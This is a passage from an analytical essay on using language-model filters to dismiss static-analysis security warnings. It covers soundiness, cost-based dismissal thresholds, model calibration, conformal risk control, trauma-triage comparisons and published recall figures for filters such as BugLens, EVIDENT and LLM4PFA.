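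Facebook also tolerates more false alarms where a miss could harm security or privacy. Its security scanner, Zoncolan, comments on a code change only for very reliable kinds of warning. Less certain warnings go to the security engineer on duty, and the rest go on a list that specialists can search. Over six months, Zoncolan's checks on new changes prevented 211 severe problems, and the specialists' list turned up another 122. The list also covers old code, so not all of the 122 came from warnings withheld from developers, but they show that warnings too uncertain to show every developer can still be worth keeping.

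The companies' evidence is also open to distrust. Programmers notice false alarms immediately and seldom notice misses, so a company selling them a tool will tend to reduce false alarms even when misses do more harm. Bessey and colleagues acknowledge that customers hardly care about missed bugs, because they don't see them, unless they have planted a bug as a test or just suffered from one. An error in the group's early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months.

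Coverity's false-alarm suppression became far more sophisticated than in the research version because users never had to follow its reasoning. A language-model filter can be complex for the same reason. None of these companies ran a controlled experiment on reviewers' attention, so their experience is better evidence for keeping false alarms low than for any particular limit.

### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities

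The pressure to filter has grown because AI now finds flaws faster than people can deal with them. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) already described human capacity as the bottleneck, and the forecast in its title was far too low.

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. By mid-November, the total for 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double that of 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). The count comes from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a slightly lower count of 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. The totals are rough because organizations differ in what they report. Linux, for example,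 began issuing its own CVEs in 2024 and assigned them to thousands of bug fixes (Epoch AI, 2026).

Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Microsoft's October release carried 1,415 advisories and that attackers had exploited only one of the flaws it covered. Before June, Microsoft had averaged about 100 advisories a month.

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities for which VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, regardless of when they were published. He divided that by the number of vulnerabilities published in the same six months and got about 1.4%. News reports often describe this figure as the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, which is slightly different. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023 and fell because publications grew faster than exploitation,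 which rose by 10% over the previous six months. Garrity warns that exploitation often comes to light months or years after publication, so nobody yet knows what share of this year's vulnerabilities attackers will exploit.

An unexploited vulnerability is a real flaw that someone may attack later, so it isn't a false alarm, even though a security team might reasonably conclude that it can ignore most new ones. Among flaws that attackers did exploit, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. A decision to dismiss a flaw because nobody has attacked it can therefore become wrong within a few months, even if the code stays the same.

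Reviewers can also miss bugs that the filter correctly passed on, because there are too many warnings to read. A reviewer with time for 200 of EVIDENT's 394 warnings finds about 25 of 50 bugs. If the number of incoming warnings doubles and the proportions stay the same, that reviewer still finds about 25 bugs, but out of 100.

### Choosing what to miss

If keeping the alert queue usable means missing some dangers, a team can at least try to choose which ones. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a self-described manifesto, argues for making such choices openly.

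Its first premise is that some language features, such as reflection and eval, let a program do things that nobody can reliably predict from the code. C programs can also calculate the memory address they write to, or jump from one function back to an earlier point in another. Java programs can call code written in other languages, which may change the program's data without the analyzer detecting it.

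The second premise is that these features are nearly everywhere. An analyzer that accepted only programs without them would reject most real software.

The third is that treating them conservatively makes the results useless. Suppose a Java program reads the name of a class from a file and creates an object of that class. A fully conservative analysis has to assume that the object could belong to any class, including one loaded at runtime. A call on that object might then run any of a huge number of functions, each of which calls others. The call graph ends up connecting almost everything, so a filter that dismisses vulnerabilities in unreachable code can dismiss almost nothing. Tracking all these possibilities also slows the analysis.

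The last premise is that most users don't need full soundness. Livshits and colleagues mention code editors, general bug finders and security analyses, and point out that people already find unsound tools useful. This is the weakest premise when the argument is applied to a triage filter. Xie and colleagues had named security-critical software as a likely market for sound tools, because a single missed bug there could be catastrophic. Also, a detector that misses half the bugs still finds others that nobody might have found without it, whereas a filter can only pass on or lose dangers that a detector has already found.

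The manifesto concludes that researchers should accept soundy analyses, but that anyone publishing one should name the features it leaves out and measure how much the omissions affect results on the programs tested, for example by running those programs and checking whether the analysis covers what they do. Knowing that a tool is sound except for eval is little use if all the programs one cares about use eval. Livshits and colleagues wanted studies of how common each feature is, since the experts they asked couldn't name one reliable survey of C's dangerous features. For reachability, the equivalent question is how often call graphs lack paths that exist.

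### Soundness after the manifesto

Vardoulakis and Smaragdakis, who both helped write the manifesto, have not abandoned soundness. Vardoulakis wrote in a 2019 blog post about *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that unsoundness is often unavoidable in practical tools, but Smaragdakis's *From Soundiness to Soundness* proposes two ways to recover some of what soundy tools give up.

He calls the first empirical soundness, which means measuring how much an analysis misses and reducing that towards zero. For example, if a program creates an object of an unknown class and later treats it as an Event, the analysis can infer that it was probably an Event from the start. Soundness in the strict sense has no degrees, but with a measured miss rate we can call one analysis more sound than another.

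The second is defensive analysis, which keeps the full guarantee but gives answers for only part of a program. It lists the possible values of a variable only when it can guarantee that the list is complete. Otherwise it leaves the list empty, meaning the variable could hold anything. On realistic programs, it produced complete lists for about 40% of variables. A filter built this way could dismiss alerts that depend only on those variables. It would have to abstain on the others, so the queue would stay long, as it does with EVIDENT.

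### Gaps that attackers look for

A miss rate measured on accidental bugs may understate how often a scanner misses deliberate attacks, because attackers can choose methods that suit the scanner's weaknesses. If a company's tools ignore reflection, an attacker can concentrate on code that runs through reflection, and someone planting malicious code can hide it there. Attackers also have better tools for such searches than they did in 2015. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to compare software versions and exploit flaws that a patch reveals.

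Publishing a tool's gaps helps attackers somewhat, but they can often find the gaps themselves by running the same tool. Defenders benefit more, since they can search their code for reflection and have a person check the alerts that depend on it. They can do this only for gaps that somebody has identified.

A language model has no list of features that it ignores by design, and if a developer asks it to list its weaknesses, the list may not match its behavior. Its verdicts can change from run to run, so a correct verdict on one piece of code is weak evidence that the next will be correct. An attacker can also write code that looks safe to a model. The check in the Android audio driver misled both a model and human reviewers, though nobody intended it to.

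A team can know from the documentation where an analyzer misses dangers, but the analyzer can still miss more of them than a language model whose judgments are undocumented. An analyzer that ignores reflection may miss every danger that depends on it, whereas a model might read the configuration file, see which class the program will load and follow the call.

### What "soundy" could mean for a language model

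Strictly, the term doesn't apply to a language model's verdicts on code. The model doesn't guarantee full coverage of any part of the programming language, so there is no guarantee to list exceptions to.

The term "soundy" can describe a system that restricts the model, as EVIDENT does by leaving the verdict to an analyzer. A team could also use ordinary code to send every alert that involves reflection or a number changing size to a person instead of the model. The model could still be wrong about the rest, so the filter wouldn't be soundy, but the team would know which alerts the model could never dismiss.

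For the model's own verdicts, the closest substitute is a measured miss rate, as in empirical soundness. The table below turns the manifesto's requests into a disclosure for a language-model filter.

| What the manifesto asks of an analysis | Nearest equivalent for a language-model filter |
|---|---|
| Name the features it handles unsoundly | Name the kinds of alert it may dismiss, with its recall on each and the number of real dangers tested |
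| Explain what the unsoundness implies | Publish examples of wrong dismissals and their causes |
| Measure the effect on the programs analyzed | Measure recall on the user's own code as well as on public benchmarks |
| Compare results with what programs do when they run | Check old dismissals against dangers that later come to light |

A model also requires some disclosures that were not relevant to the manifesto, including its version, its instructions and tools, how often its verdict changes between runs, and its recall on code written to mislead it.

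Facebook does something like the last row of the table for its Zoncolan scanner. It counts vulnerabilities that Zoncolan should have reported but didn't, and that other security work found. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports about 11. This is a minimum, because it excludes vulnerabilities that nobody has found.

Reporting recall for each kind of alert would take far more known dangers than most tests contain. If a test contains 59 real dangers and the filter keeps them all, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 real dangers with no misses, and each kind of alert needs its own set.

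The figures also go out of date when the model changes. Customers objected when known bugs disappeared from Coverity's reports, so Bessey and colleagues banned randomness from the analysis and tried to keep changes in the reported bugs below 5% from one release to the next. BugLens showed that replacing a filter's language model can change its results by far more than 5%.

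## The case for setting the threshold by cost

A team can set the threshold by assigning a cost to a missed danger and to a review, then calculating how likely a danger must be before an alert is worth reading. Two other rules leave out the cost of a miss. A team that dismisses only what it has ruled out acts as if no number of saved reviews could make up for one missed danger, while keeping false alarms below 20% of the queue means accepting however many misses that takes.

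### Deriving the threshold

Suppose reading an alert costs r, a missed danger costs L on average, and a reviewer who reads about a real danger recognizes it with probability h. The filter estimates that the alert is real with probability p.

If the filter dismisses the alert, the expected loss is pL. If it keeps the alert, the team pays r for the review and still has an expected loss of p(1 − h)L, because the reviewer may miss the danger too. Dismissing is cheaper when pL < r + p(1 − h)L, which simplifies to

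p < r / (hL).

Setting the threshold by cost applies a general rule from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to make the decision with the lowest expected cost.

A 15-minute review costs $20 at $80 an hour. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study in industry, reports that manual inspection takes 10 to 20 minutes per warning. If a missed danger costs $100,000 and reviewers catch 80% of the dangers they read about, the threshold is 20/80,000, or 1 in 4,000. Four thousand alerts with exactly that probability contain one real danger on average. Reading them all costs $80,000 and prevents an expected $80,000 in losses (80% of $100,000).

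For a loss of $10,000 the threshold is 1 in 400, and for $1 million it is 1 in 40,000. The threshold also rises when reviewers miss more dangers. If they caught only one in eight, the filter should dismiss anything below 1 in 625, because an alert is less useful when the reviewer will probably overlook the danger.

At these prices, the filter from the thousand-alert example costs more than it saves. Its 898 dismissals saved $17,960 in reviews, but it missed five dangers, and reviewers would have caught four of them, avoiding $400,000 in losses. The filter is cheaper than reviewing every alert only if a missed danger costs less than about $4,500. To be worth using at $100,000 per missed danger, it would need a recall of about 99.6% while dismissing the same false alarms.

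### Can a model tell 1 in 4,000 from 1 in 100?

The rule works only if the filter's probabilities are calibrated, so that about 1% of the alerts it gives a 1% chance of being real turn out to be real. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how sure they were of their answers to several kinds of question. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct.

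The error varied, so subtracting nine points would not fix it. In one test, the models predicted a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the prediction was close. Life tables supplied the true chance. The models overestimated their chance of being within one year (34.2%, against a true figure of 9.6%) but underestimated their chance of being within 20 years (80.5%, against 92.0%). Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found a similar pattern in six open-weight models, which were most overconfident on the tasks they most often got wrong. A triage filter with this pattern would dismiss some of the hardest alerts with unwarranted confidence.

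Models that reason before answering did much better, with a correlation of 0.94 between stated and true chances on the life-expectancy test, compared with 0.48 for the others. The models of late 2026 may well be better calibrated than those tested. But a threshold of 1 in 4,000 also requires very fine distinctions, and the models often answered in multiples of 5%, a step 200 times the threshold. The reasoning models did so in 61% of their answers and the others in 91%.

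Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *ConformalGuard* when they asked models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values, none between 0 and 5%, and GPT-4o gave ten, none between 0 and 10%. The usual remedy is recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores by comparing them with known answers. But recalibration can't separate two emails with the same score, and the two standard methods that Bista and colleagues tried changed neither model's decisions.

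A filter like this has to dismiss either every alert scored 0 or none of them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 4,000 of those alerts are real, a team would have to check about 12,000 of them and find no danger. At $20 per check, that would cost $240,000, which is more than the cost of two missed dangers.

Averaging three runs of GPT-4o, with some randomness in its answers, made its scores finer, raising the number of distinct values from 33 to 105. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its own accuracy and steers its stated confidence towards that estimate. This reduced calibration error in every model tested, but it requires access to the model's internals. A company has that access if it runs a small model itself, but the model's stated confidence may be useless without the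 correction. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence scores more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Most of this evidence comes from trivia, emails and text extraction. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that few studies have examined calibration in software engineering, and that those studies often found that a model's confidence did not match whether its code worked. At present, a filter's estimate that an alert has a 0.025% chance of being real is not a good enough reason to dismiss the alert.

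### The prices hidden in accuracy and F1

A team without trustworthy probabilities can still apply the cost rule to a filter's total counts. In the Android test by Li and colleagues, BugLens with GPT-5.5 dismissed 141 warnings, including 14 bugs, while EVIDENT dismissed 102 and lost no bugs. BugLens saves 39 more reviews but loses 14 more bugs, so it is the worse choice if a missed bug costs more than about 2.8 reviews, or $56 at $20 per review. If reviewers catch only 80% of the bugs in the warnings they read, the break-even cost is still only about $70. Model fees are about the same for both systems.

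The other filters in the test break even at similar prices. The table compares each with EVIDENT running on the same model and assumes that reviewers catch every bug.

| Filter and model | Extra reviews saved | Extra bugs lost | Break-even price of a missed bug, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 | 18 | 2.2 |
| Codex told to avoid misses, GPT-5.5 | 32 | 11 | 2.9 |
| BugLens, GPT-5.5 | 39 | 14 | 2.8 |
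| BugLens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 14 | 3.1 |
| BugLens, GLM-5.1 | 55 | 17 | 3.2 |
| BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini | −46 | 4 | None, because it is worse on both counts |

Yet BugLens with GPT-5.5 is more accurate than EVIDENT, at 76.5% compared with 71.0%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing a threshold for accuracy amounts to setting it at one half, so that a filter dismisses anything more likely to be false than real. Under the cost rule, that threshold is right only if a missed danger costs as much as two reviews, which is $40 for a kernel bug at $20 a review. BugLens does better on accuracy because this ratio of two is below 2.8, the point at which the two filters break even.

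Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences not about healthcare, accuracy was the most common metric for evaluating this kind of classifier, and more than half of the papers used it.

Researchers often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, when real cases are rare. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. EVIDENT's F1 on the Android warnings is 0.58 and BugLens's is 0.53, so F1 ranks this pair correctly. But a best F1 of 0.58 corresponds to a threshold of 0.29, which is right only if missing a bug is 3.4 times as bad as doing one review.

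F1 can favor the worse filter because it gives missed dangers too little weight. Suppose a thousand alerts include 50 real dangers. One filter keeps all 50 along with 300 false alarms, and another keeps 35 along with 20 false alarms. The first has an F1 of 0.25 and the second has 0.67. The second filter misses 15 dangers to save 295 reviews, which is a good trade only if missing a danger is less bad than doing about 20 extra reviews.

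The weight that F1 gives a missed danger relative to a false alarm also changes between batches of alerts. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being real. Maximizing F1 means keeping the item if it is the most likely in its batch to be real, but rejecting it if all the others have a 50% chance, because the threshold then rises to about a third. A filter tuned this way could keep an alert on a quiet day but dismiss the same alert on a day with many dangers, though missing it would do the same harm.

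### When nobody can put a figure on the loss

Few teams know what a missed danger would cost them, but many could estimate a range. Flores and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers over the plausible range of costs, which is often enough to choose one. For example, a team that estimates the loss from a kernel bug at between $1,000 and $1 million should prefer EVIDENT to every other filter in the table.

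A team that can't give even a range for the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm could limit the miss rate directly. In Neyman–Pearson classification, the user sets a limit on the rate of the more serious error and then minimizes the rate of the other within that limit. For example, a triage filter might have to miss no more than 1% of dangers while raising as few false alarms as possible.

A limit on the miss rate still implies a price for each miss, and that price depends on the base rate. If 50 of 1,000 alerts are real dangers, a 1% miss rate means missing half a danger on average. At the prices used above, that costs $40,000, while dismissing every false alarm would save only $19,000. If just one alert in 1,000 is real, the same miss rate costs $800 and could save nearly $20,000. A 1% limit is therefore too loose for the first stream of alerts and stricter than necessary for the second.

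A team may also find it easier to set a limit for abstention than to name a loss, but the two amount to the same choice. Under Chow's rule (1970), a classifier abstains when its chance of being wrong is above a limit, and the best limit is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. For a triage filter, abstaining costs one review, so Chow's rule gives the same threshold as the cost formula with a perfect reviewer.

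Abstention is more useful when a filter can also act on an alert, for example by blocking a command without asking anyone. The filter needs one limit for dismissing and another for acting, and people review the cases in between. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) gives a method for setting both limits from known cases. If those cases can't show that both limits hold, the classifier makes no decisions.

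No method can avoid a minimum amount of abstention. Kotte considers a model that is wrong on 24% of cases and may be wrong on at most 10% of those it decides. Even if it abstained only on cases it would get wrong, it would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of all cases.

### Setting a threshold from known dangers

To enforce a limit on misses, a team needs a set of alerts it knows are real. The obvious method, setting the threshold so that the filter misses no more than the permitted share of that set, can still break the limit on new cases. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5% in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. About half of the resulting classifiers broke the limit, because a random sample is about as likely to be easier than the whole population as it is to be harder.

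A safer method is to run the filter on n known dangers, note the lowest score any of them gets, and then dismiss only alerts that score below it. If the next danger comes from the same source as the known ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among all n + 1. The chance that it scores below all the others and is dismissed is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 known dangers, the expected miss rate is at most 1%.

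*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) generalizes this method. Each known case gets a loss between 0 and 1, which must never rise as the filter becomes more cautious. In the version from *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, the user adds up the losses on the n known cases, adds 1, and divides by n + 1. The extra 1 is the largest possible loss, assigned to the next case. The user then picks the least cautious setting at which the result stays within the limit. With 99 known dangers and no misses, the result is (0 + 1)/100, or 1%.

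Conformal risk control helps a team that can compare harms but can't price them. The team might count a missed flaw that lets attackers take over a server as 1 and a missed flaw that only crashes a program as 0.1, and then limit the average loss. The original method doesn't cover a limit on the share of dismissals that are wrong, because that share can rise when the filter becomes more cautious and dismisses fewer alerts. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method's guarantee to losses that can rise in this way.

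The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 dangers that the team might have collected. The chance that the threshold from any one set misses more than 1% of dangers is as high as 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. The team would need 299 dangers to bring that chance below 5%. A test also needs 299 dangers, with none missed, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

If a team sets the threshold at the lowest score among known dangers, a single danger that the filter scores 0 brings the threshold down to 0, and the filter then dismisses nothing. A team with more known dangers can use the second-lowest score instead. It then needs 199 known dangers for an expected miss rate of 1%, and 473 for 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%.

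When a model gives only a few distinct scores, limiting one type of error can cause more of the other than necessary. Bista and colleagues limited false alarms, allowing at most 1% of legitimate emails to trigger an intervention. No available threshold on GPT-4o's scores gave a rate near 1%, so the method had to use a much stricter one, and the share of bad emails caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Likewise, a filter with ten possible scores could produce far more false alarms than a limit on missed dangers requires.

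All these guarantees assume that future dangers resemble past ones. The formal condition, exchangeability, is that the known dangers and the next one are equally likely to appear in any order. According to *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, the base rate can change without harm as long as the dangers keep the same mix of characteristics. Security teams have reason to doubt that the mix will stay the same, because their known dangers are only the ones somebody found, and attackers change their methods.

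The guarantees often fail when the assumption doesn't hold. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate was above the target, and 14 of them missed the target. In the email study, a small model calibrated on one collection of legitimate emails flagged 2.1% of another, about twice its limit.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for when dangers and false alarms both change, but the method needs data from the new situation. A team can also watch for changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a detector on 800 streams of inputs that changed partway through. The detector raised an alarm in every test, but in 106 of them it also raised one before the change or on an unchanged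 comparison stream. After an alarm, the team has no guarantee until it collects new examples of dangers and recalibrates.

### A fixed number of reviews

The cost rule described so far applies when a team can always pay for one more review, but many teams have a fixed number of reviewers. If they can read only 100 alerts a day, keeping one alert means leaving out another, so the team can't set a threshold for each alert separately.

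Reading an alert prevents an expected loss of phL. A team that can review 100 alerts prevents the most loss by reading the 100 with the highest phL. If L and h are the same for every alert, they don't affect the order, so the team should read the most likely dangers first. If some dangers would do more harm than others, it should rank alerts by probability times loss. If some alerts take longer to read, it should also divide each alert's score by the time needed to review it.

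A ranking requires much less of the filter than a threshold does. The model can be overconfident as long as it puts the alerts in the right order, and the team doesn't need to estimate L. Tied scores are still a problem, because if the model gives 300 alerts the same score, the team can't use the scores to choose among them.

A team can also use a language model to rank warnings when it wouldn't trust the model to dismiss any. A reviewer who read 100 of EVIDENT's 394 warnings at random would find about 13 of the 50 bugs. If BugLens sorted the warnings first, and marked bugs and false alarms as suspicious at the same rates as in the Android test (65% and 21%), about 104 warnings would go to the front of the queue, including 32 or 33 bugs. The reviewer would then find about 31 bugs in the first 100 warnings. This is probably optimistic, since the false alarms that EVIDENT can't remove may also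 be harder for BugLens. If BugLens marked twice as many false alarms as suspicious, the reviewer would still find about 19 bugs. The bugs that BugLens failed to mark would be at the back of the queue, where a team with more time could reach them.

The team can then use the cost formula to check whether it has enough reviewers. Suppose the last alert it has time to read has a 2% chance of being real. Reading that alert costs $20 and prevents an expected loss of $1,600. The next alert is probably worth nearly as much, so the team should hire more reviewers.

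### An exchange rate from trauma care

Hospitals have faced the same trade-off for decades when deciding whether to call the full trauma team for an injured patient arriving by ambulance. Failing to call it for a severely injured patient is under-triage, and calling it for someone who didn't need it is over-triage. The American College of Surgeons suggests limits of 5% for under-triage and 25–35% for over-triage, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*.

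The College's 5% limit is easy to misread because it is a share of dismissals. *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* points out that the College divides missed patients by all patients for whom the hospital did not call the full team. In the Swedish study *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, 50 severely injured patients did not get the full team. They made up 4.8% by the College's type of calculation, just inside the limit, but 53.8% of all the severely injured.

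When the limit on missed patients is set as a share of dismissals, it implies how many team calls a hospital weighs against one miss. If the limit allows one in 20 patients treated without the full team to be severely injured, the hospital saves 20 calls for each patient it misses. A hospital that accepts this limit when it could call the team for everyone is treating a missed patient as no worse than 20 calls.

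The Swiss study *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* evaluates two changes to a hospital's criteria for calling its trauma team. The hospital calls the team for anyone who was in a car or truck in certain accidents. Dropping that criterion would have avoided 257 unnecessary calls and missed eight additional severely injured patients, or 33 calls saved per patient missed. Requiring a much lower level of consciousness before calling the team would have avoided 28 unnecessary calls and missed nine additional patients, or about four calls saved per patient missed. If missing one patient is as bad as making 20 unnecessary calls, the hospital should drop the car and truck criterion and keep its present rule on consciousness.

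A limit on the miss rate alone wouldn't distinguish the two changes. Each would raise the study's under-triage rate from 4.6% to about 7%, so a hospital with a strict 5% limit would reject both, even though one saves eight times as many calls for each missed patient. Weighing missed patients against saved calls takes that difference into account, which is its main advantage over a fixed limit.

The published limits are more a goal than a description of current practice. The Swiss hospital's actual rates were 76% for over-triage and 20% for under-triage. Still, doctors have agreed on an acceptable rate of error in decisions where patients may die, which makes it harder to argue that serious harm can never be weighed against false alarms.

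### If the loss is enormous

Some dangers seem too large for this kind of calculation. If a missed alert could lead to a $10 billion disaster, the threshold falls to 1 in 400 million. No filter can show that an alert's probability of being a real danger is that low, so the rule appears to forbid dismissing any alert.

L is the average loss from a missed danger, and most missed dangers don't end in the worst outcome. If one miss in 100,000 led to a $10 billion disaster and the rest did no harm, L would be $100,000 and the threshold would be back at 1 in 4,000. But nobody can measure a chance of 1 in 100,000, so the estimate of L could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

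If L really is $10 billion, the objection may be right, and the team should read every alert. Reading 10,000 alerts a week at $20 each costs about $10 million a year. If reviewers catch 80% of dangers, that is worth paying when the yearly chance that a filter would dismiss an alert about such a disaster is more than about 1 in 770.

The objection is weaker when the team can't read everything. Staff will dismiss alerts they have no time for, whatever the policy, and a large L is no reason to leave it to chance which ones they dismiss. Hospitals face the same limit on over-triage. *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation* warns that over-triage in a mass-casualty event uses up scarce resources and could lower overall survival.

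Reading everything may also make reviewers less careful. Suppose a filter with 90% recall gives reviewers a short queue, and they catch 80% of the dangers in it. The filter and reviewers together then catch 72% of all dangers. If the same reviewers would catch only 60% when reading the full stream, using the filter prevents more disasters. This holds for any value of L, the loss from a missed danger, because L multiplies the expected losses with and without the filter. When L is very large, the choice therefore depends mostly on how much h, the share of dangers reviewers catch in what they read, falls as the queue grows.

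## How many real bugs language models dismiss in tests

A team that sets its threshold by cost, or by a limit on misses, needs to know its filter's recall, the share of real dangers it keeps. In published tests of language-model filters, recall ranges from about a third to 100%. Some papers report other measures, but readers can often calculate recall from the figures given.

### "High recall" at Tencent

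*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* compares filters on 433 warnings about the advertising software of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Tencent's staff had identified 105 of the warnings as real bugs and 328 as false alarms.

The best method, LLM4PFA, uses conventional analysis to collect the conditions under which the program would reach the error. A language model then judges whether those conditions can hold. According to the paper's abstract, LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms "with high recall". Recall was 75% to 88%, depending on the model, so the filter dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Companies expect recall of at least 90%, according to the paper.

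With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA removed about 309 false alarms and dismissed 13 real bugs. With GPT-4o, it removed about 322 false alarms and dismissed 26 real bugs. Switching from Claude to GPT-4o would spare reviewers about 13 false alarms but miss 13 more bugs, even though accuracy is 93% with both models.

Only two setups kept at least 90% of the real bugs. Claude Opus 4 kept 94% and DeepSeek-R1 kept 90% when told to reason step by step without help from conventional analysis, but they removed only about a quarter of the false alarms.

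The study also includes LineVul, an older and smaller model trained to recognize vulnerable code. LineVul called every warning a false alarm, so its recall was zero. Its accuracy was 76%, because 76% of the warnings were false. No language model reached that accuracy with prompting alone.

The paper concludes that a language model could replace at least one round of manual review. At Tencent, a developer reviews each warning first, and a second person rechecks those the developer dismisses. If a model took over the developer's round, the second person could still catch the bugs it wrongly dismissed. Without that recheck, Tencent would miss 13 to 26 of every 105 bugs.

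### Working out recall from other figures

Xiong and Zhang treat false alarms as the positive class, so their "recall" is the removal rate. For their test on 50 warnings from open-source Java projects, they also report each outcome as a share of the completed runs, which lets readers calculate the counts.

GPT-5 ran in OpenHands, a framework that lets a model search a codebase and run commands. It correctly dismissed 58.3% of the warnings, correctly kept 12.5%, wrongly dismissed 25.0% and wrongly kept 4.2%. These shares match 48 completed runs in which GPT-5 kept 6 of 18 real vulnerabilities, a recall of 33%, and dismissed 28 of 30 false alarms.

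In the same framework, DeepSeek Chat dismissed none of the 19 real vulnerabilities but only 12 of the 31 false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 was in between, dismissing 2 of the real vulnerabilities and 21 of the false alarms. GPT-5 in a simpler framework called Aider had the highest F1 score on these warnings, 83.3%, but it dismissed 8 of the 14 real vulnerabilities in its completed runs.

Xiong and Zhang also tested one setup, Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent framework, on 50 warnings from C and C++ projects with bugs fixed in early 2026. Based on the shares reported for this test, it wrongly dismissed one of 28 real warnings and correctly dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms.

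When almost all the warnings are false, a filter can score well and still miss a large share of the real bugs. In *Memoir*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that learns from past false alarms. They tested it on CodeQL warnings about Java projects. With GPT-4o, the filter dismissed every false alarm, and 97.66% of its dismissals were correct, which gives an F1 of 98.82%.

The full set had 865 warnings, 95.66% of them false, and the researchers kept 15% for the test. That is about 130 warnings, though the number is approximate because they divided the warnings by project. In a test of that size, 97.66% of dismissals being correct must mean 125 out of 128. The filter therefore dismissed three of about five real vulnerabilities and left only about two warnings, both real. Dismissing all 130 warnings would have given an F1 of 98.0%, almost as high as the filter's.

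An F1 score can also leave it unclear how many real vulnerabilities a filter dismissed. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models, and the best reached an F1 of 0.955 on a set called OpenVuln. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVuln has 23 real warnings and 35 false alarms. If the score covers all 58 warnings together, only two results fit. If real vulnerabilities are the class to find, the filter dismissed two of the 23 and removed every false alarm. If false alarms are the class to find, it dismissed no real vulnerabilities and removed 32 of the 35 false alarms.

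### The results side by side

*VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that checks parts of the model's reasoning against the program's structure. The filter kept 85 of 90 real defects and removed 89 of 97 false alarms. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller reasoning models at Carnegie Mellon University and report recall of at least 98% on three test suites.

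| Test | Filter and model | Real bugs tested | Recall | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent study | LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 105 | 88% | 94% |
| Tencent study | LLM4PFA, DeepSeek-R1 | 105 | 86% | 95% |
| Tencent study | LLM4PFA, Qwen-3-Coder | 105 | 79% | 98% |
| Tencent study | LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 105 | 75% | 98% |
| Tencent study | LineVul | 105 | 0% | 100% |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java projects | OpenHands, DeepSeek Chat | 19 | 100% | 39% |
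| Xiong and Zhang, Java projects | OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 19 | 89% | 68% |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java projects | OpenHands, GPT-5 | 18 | 33% | 93% |
| Xiong and Zhang, C and C++ projects | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 96% | 95% |
| Xiong and Zhang, OWASP Benchmark | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,411 | 78% | About 94% |
| Guan and colleagues | Memoir, GPT-4o | About 5 | About 40% | 100% |
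| *ZeroFalse*, OpenVuln | Best of ten models | 23 | 91% or 100% | 100% or 91% |
| Chen and colleagues | VulnSAGE | 90 | 94% | 92% |
| Klieber and colleagues | o4-mini and two gpt-oss models, repeated runs | Three test suites | At least 98% | At least 94.8% |

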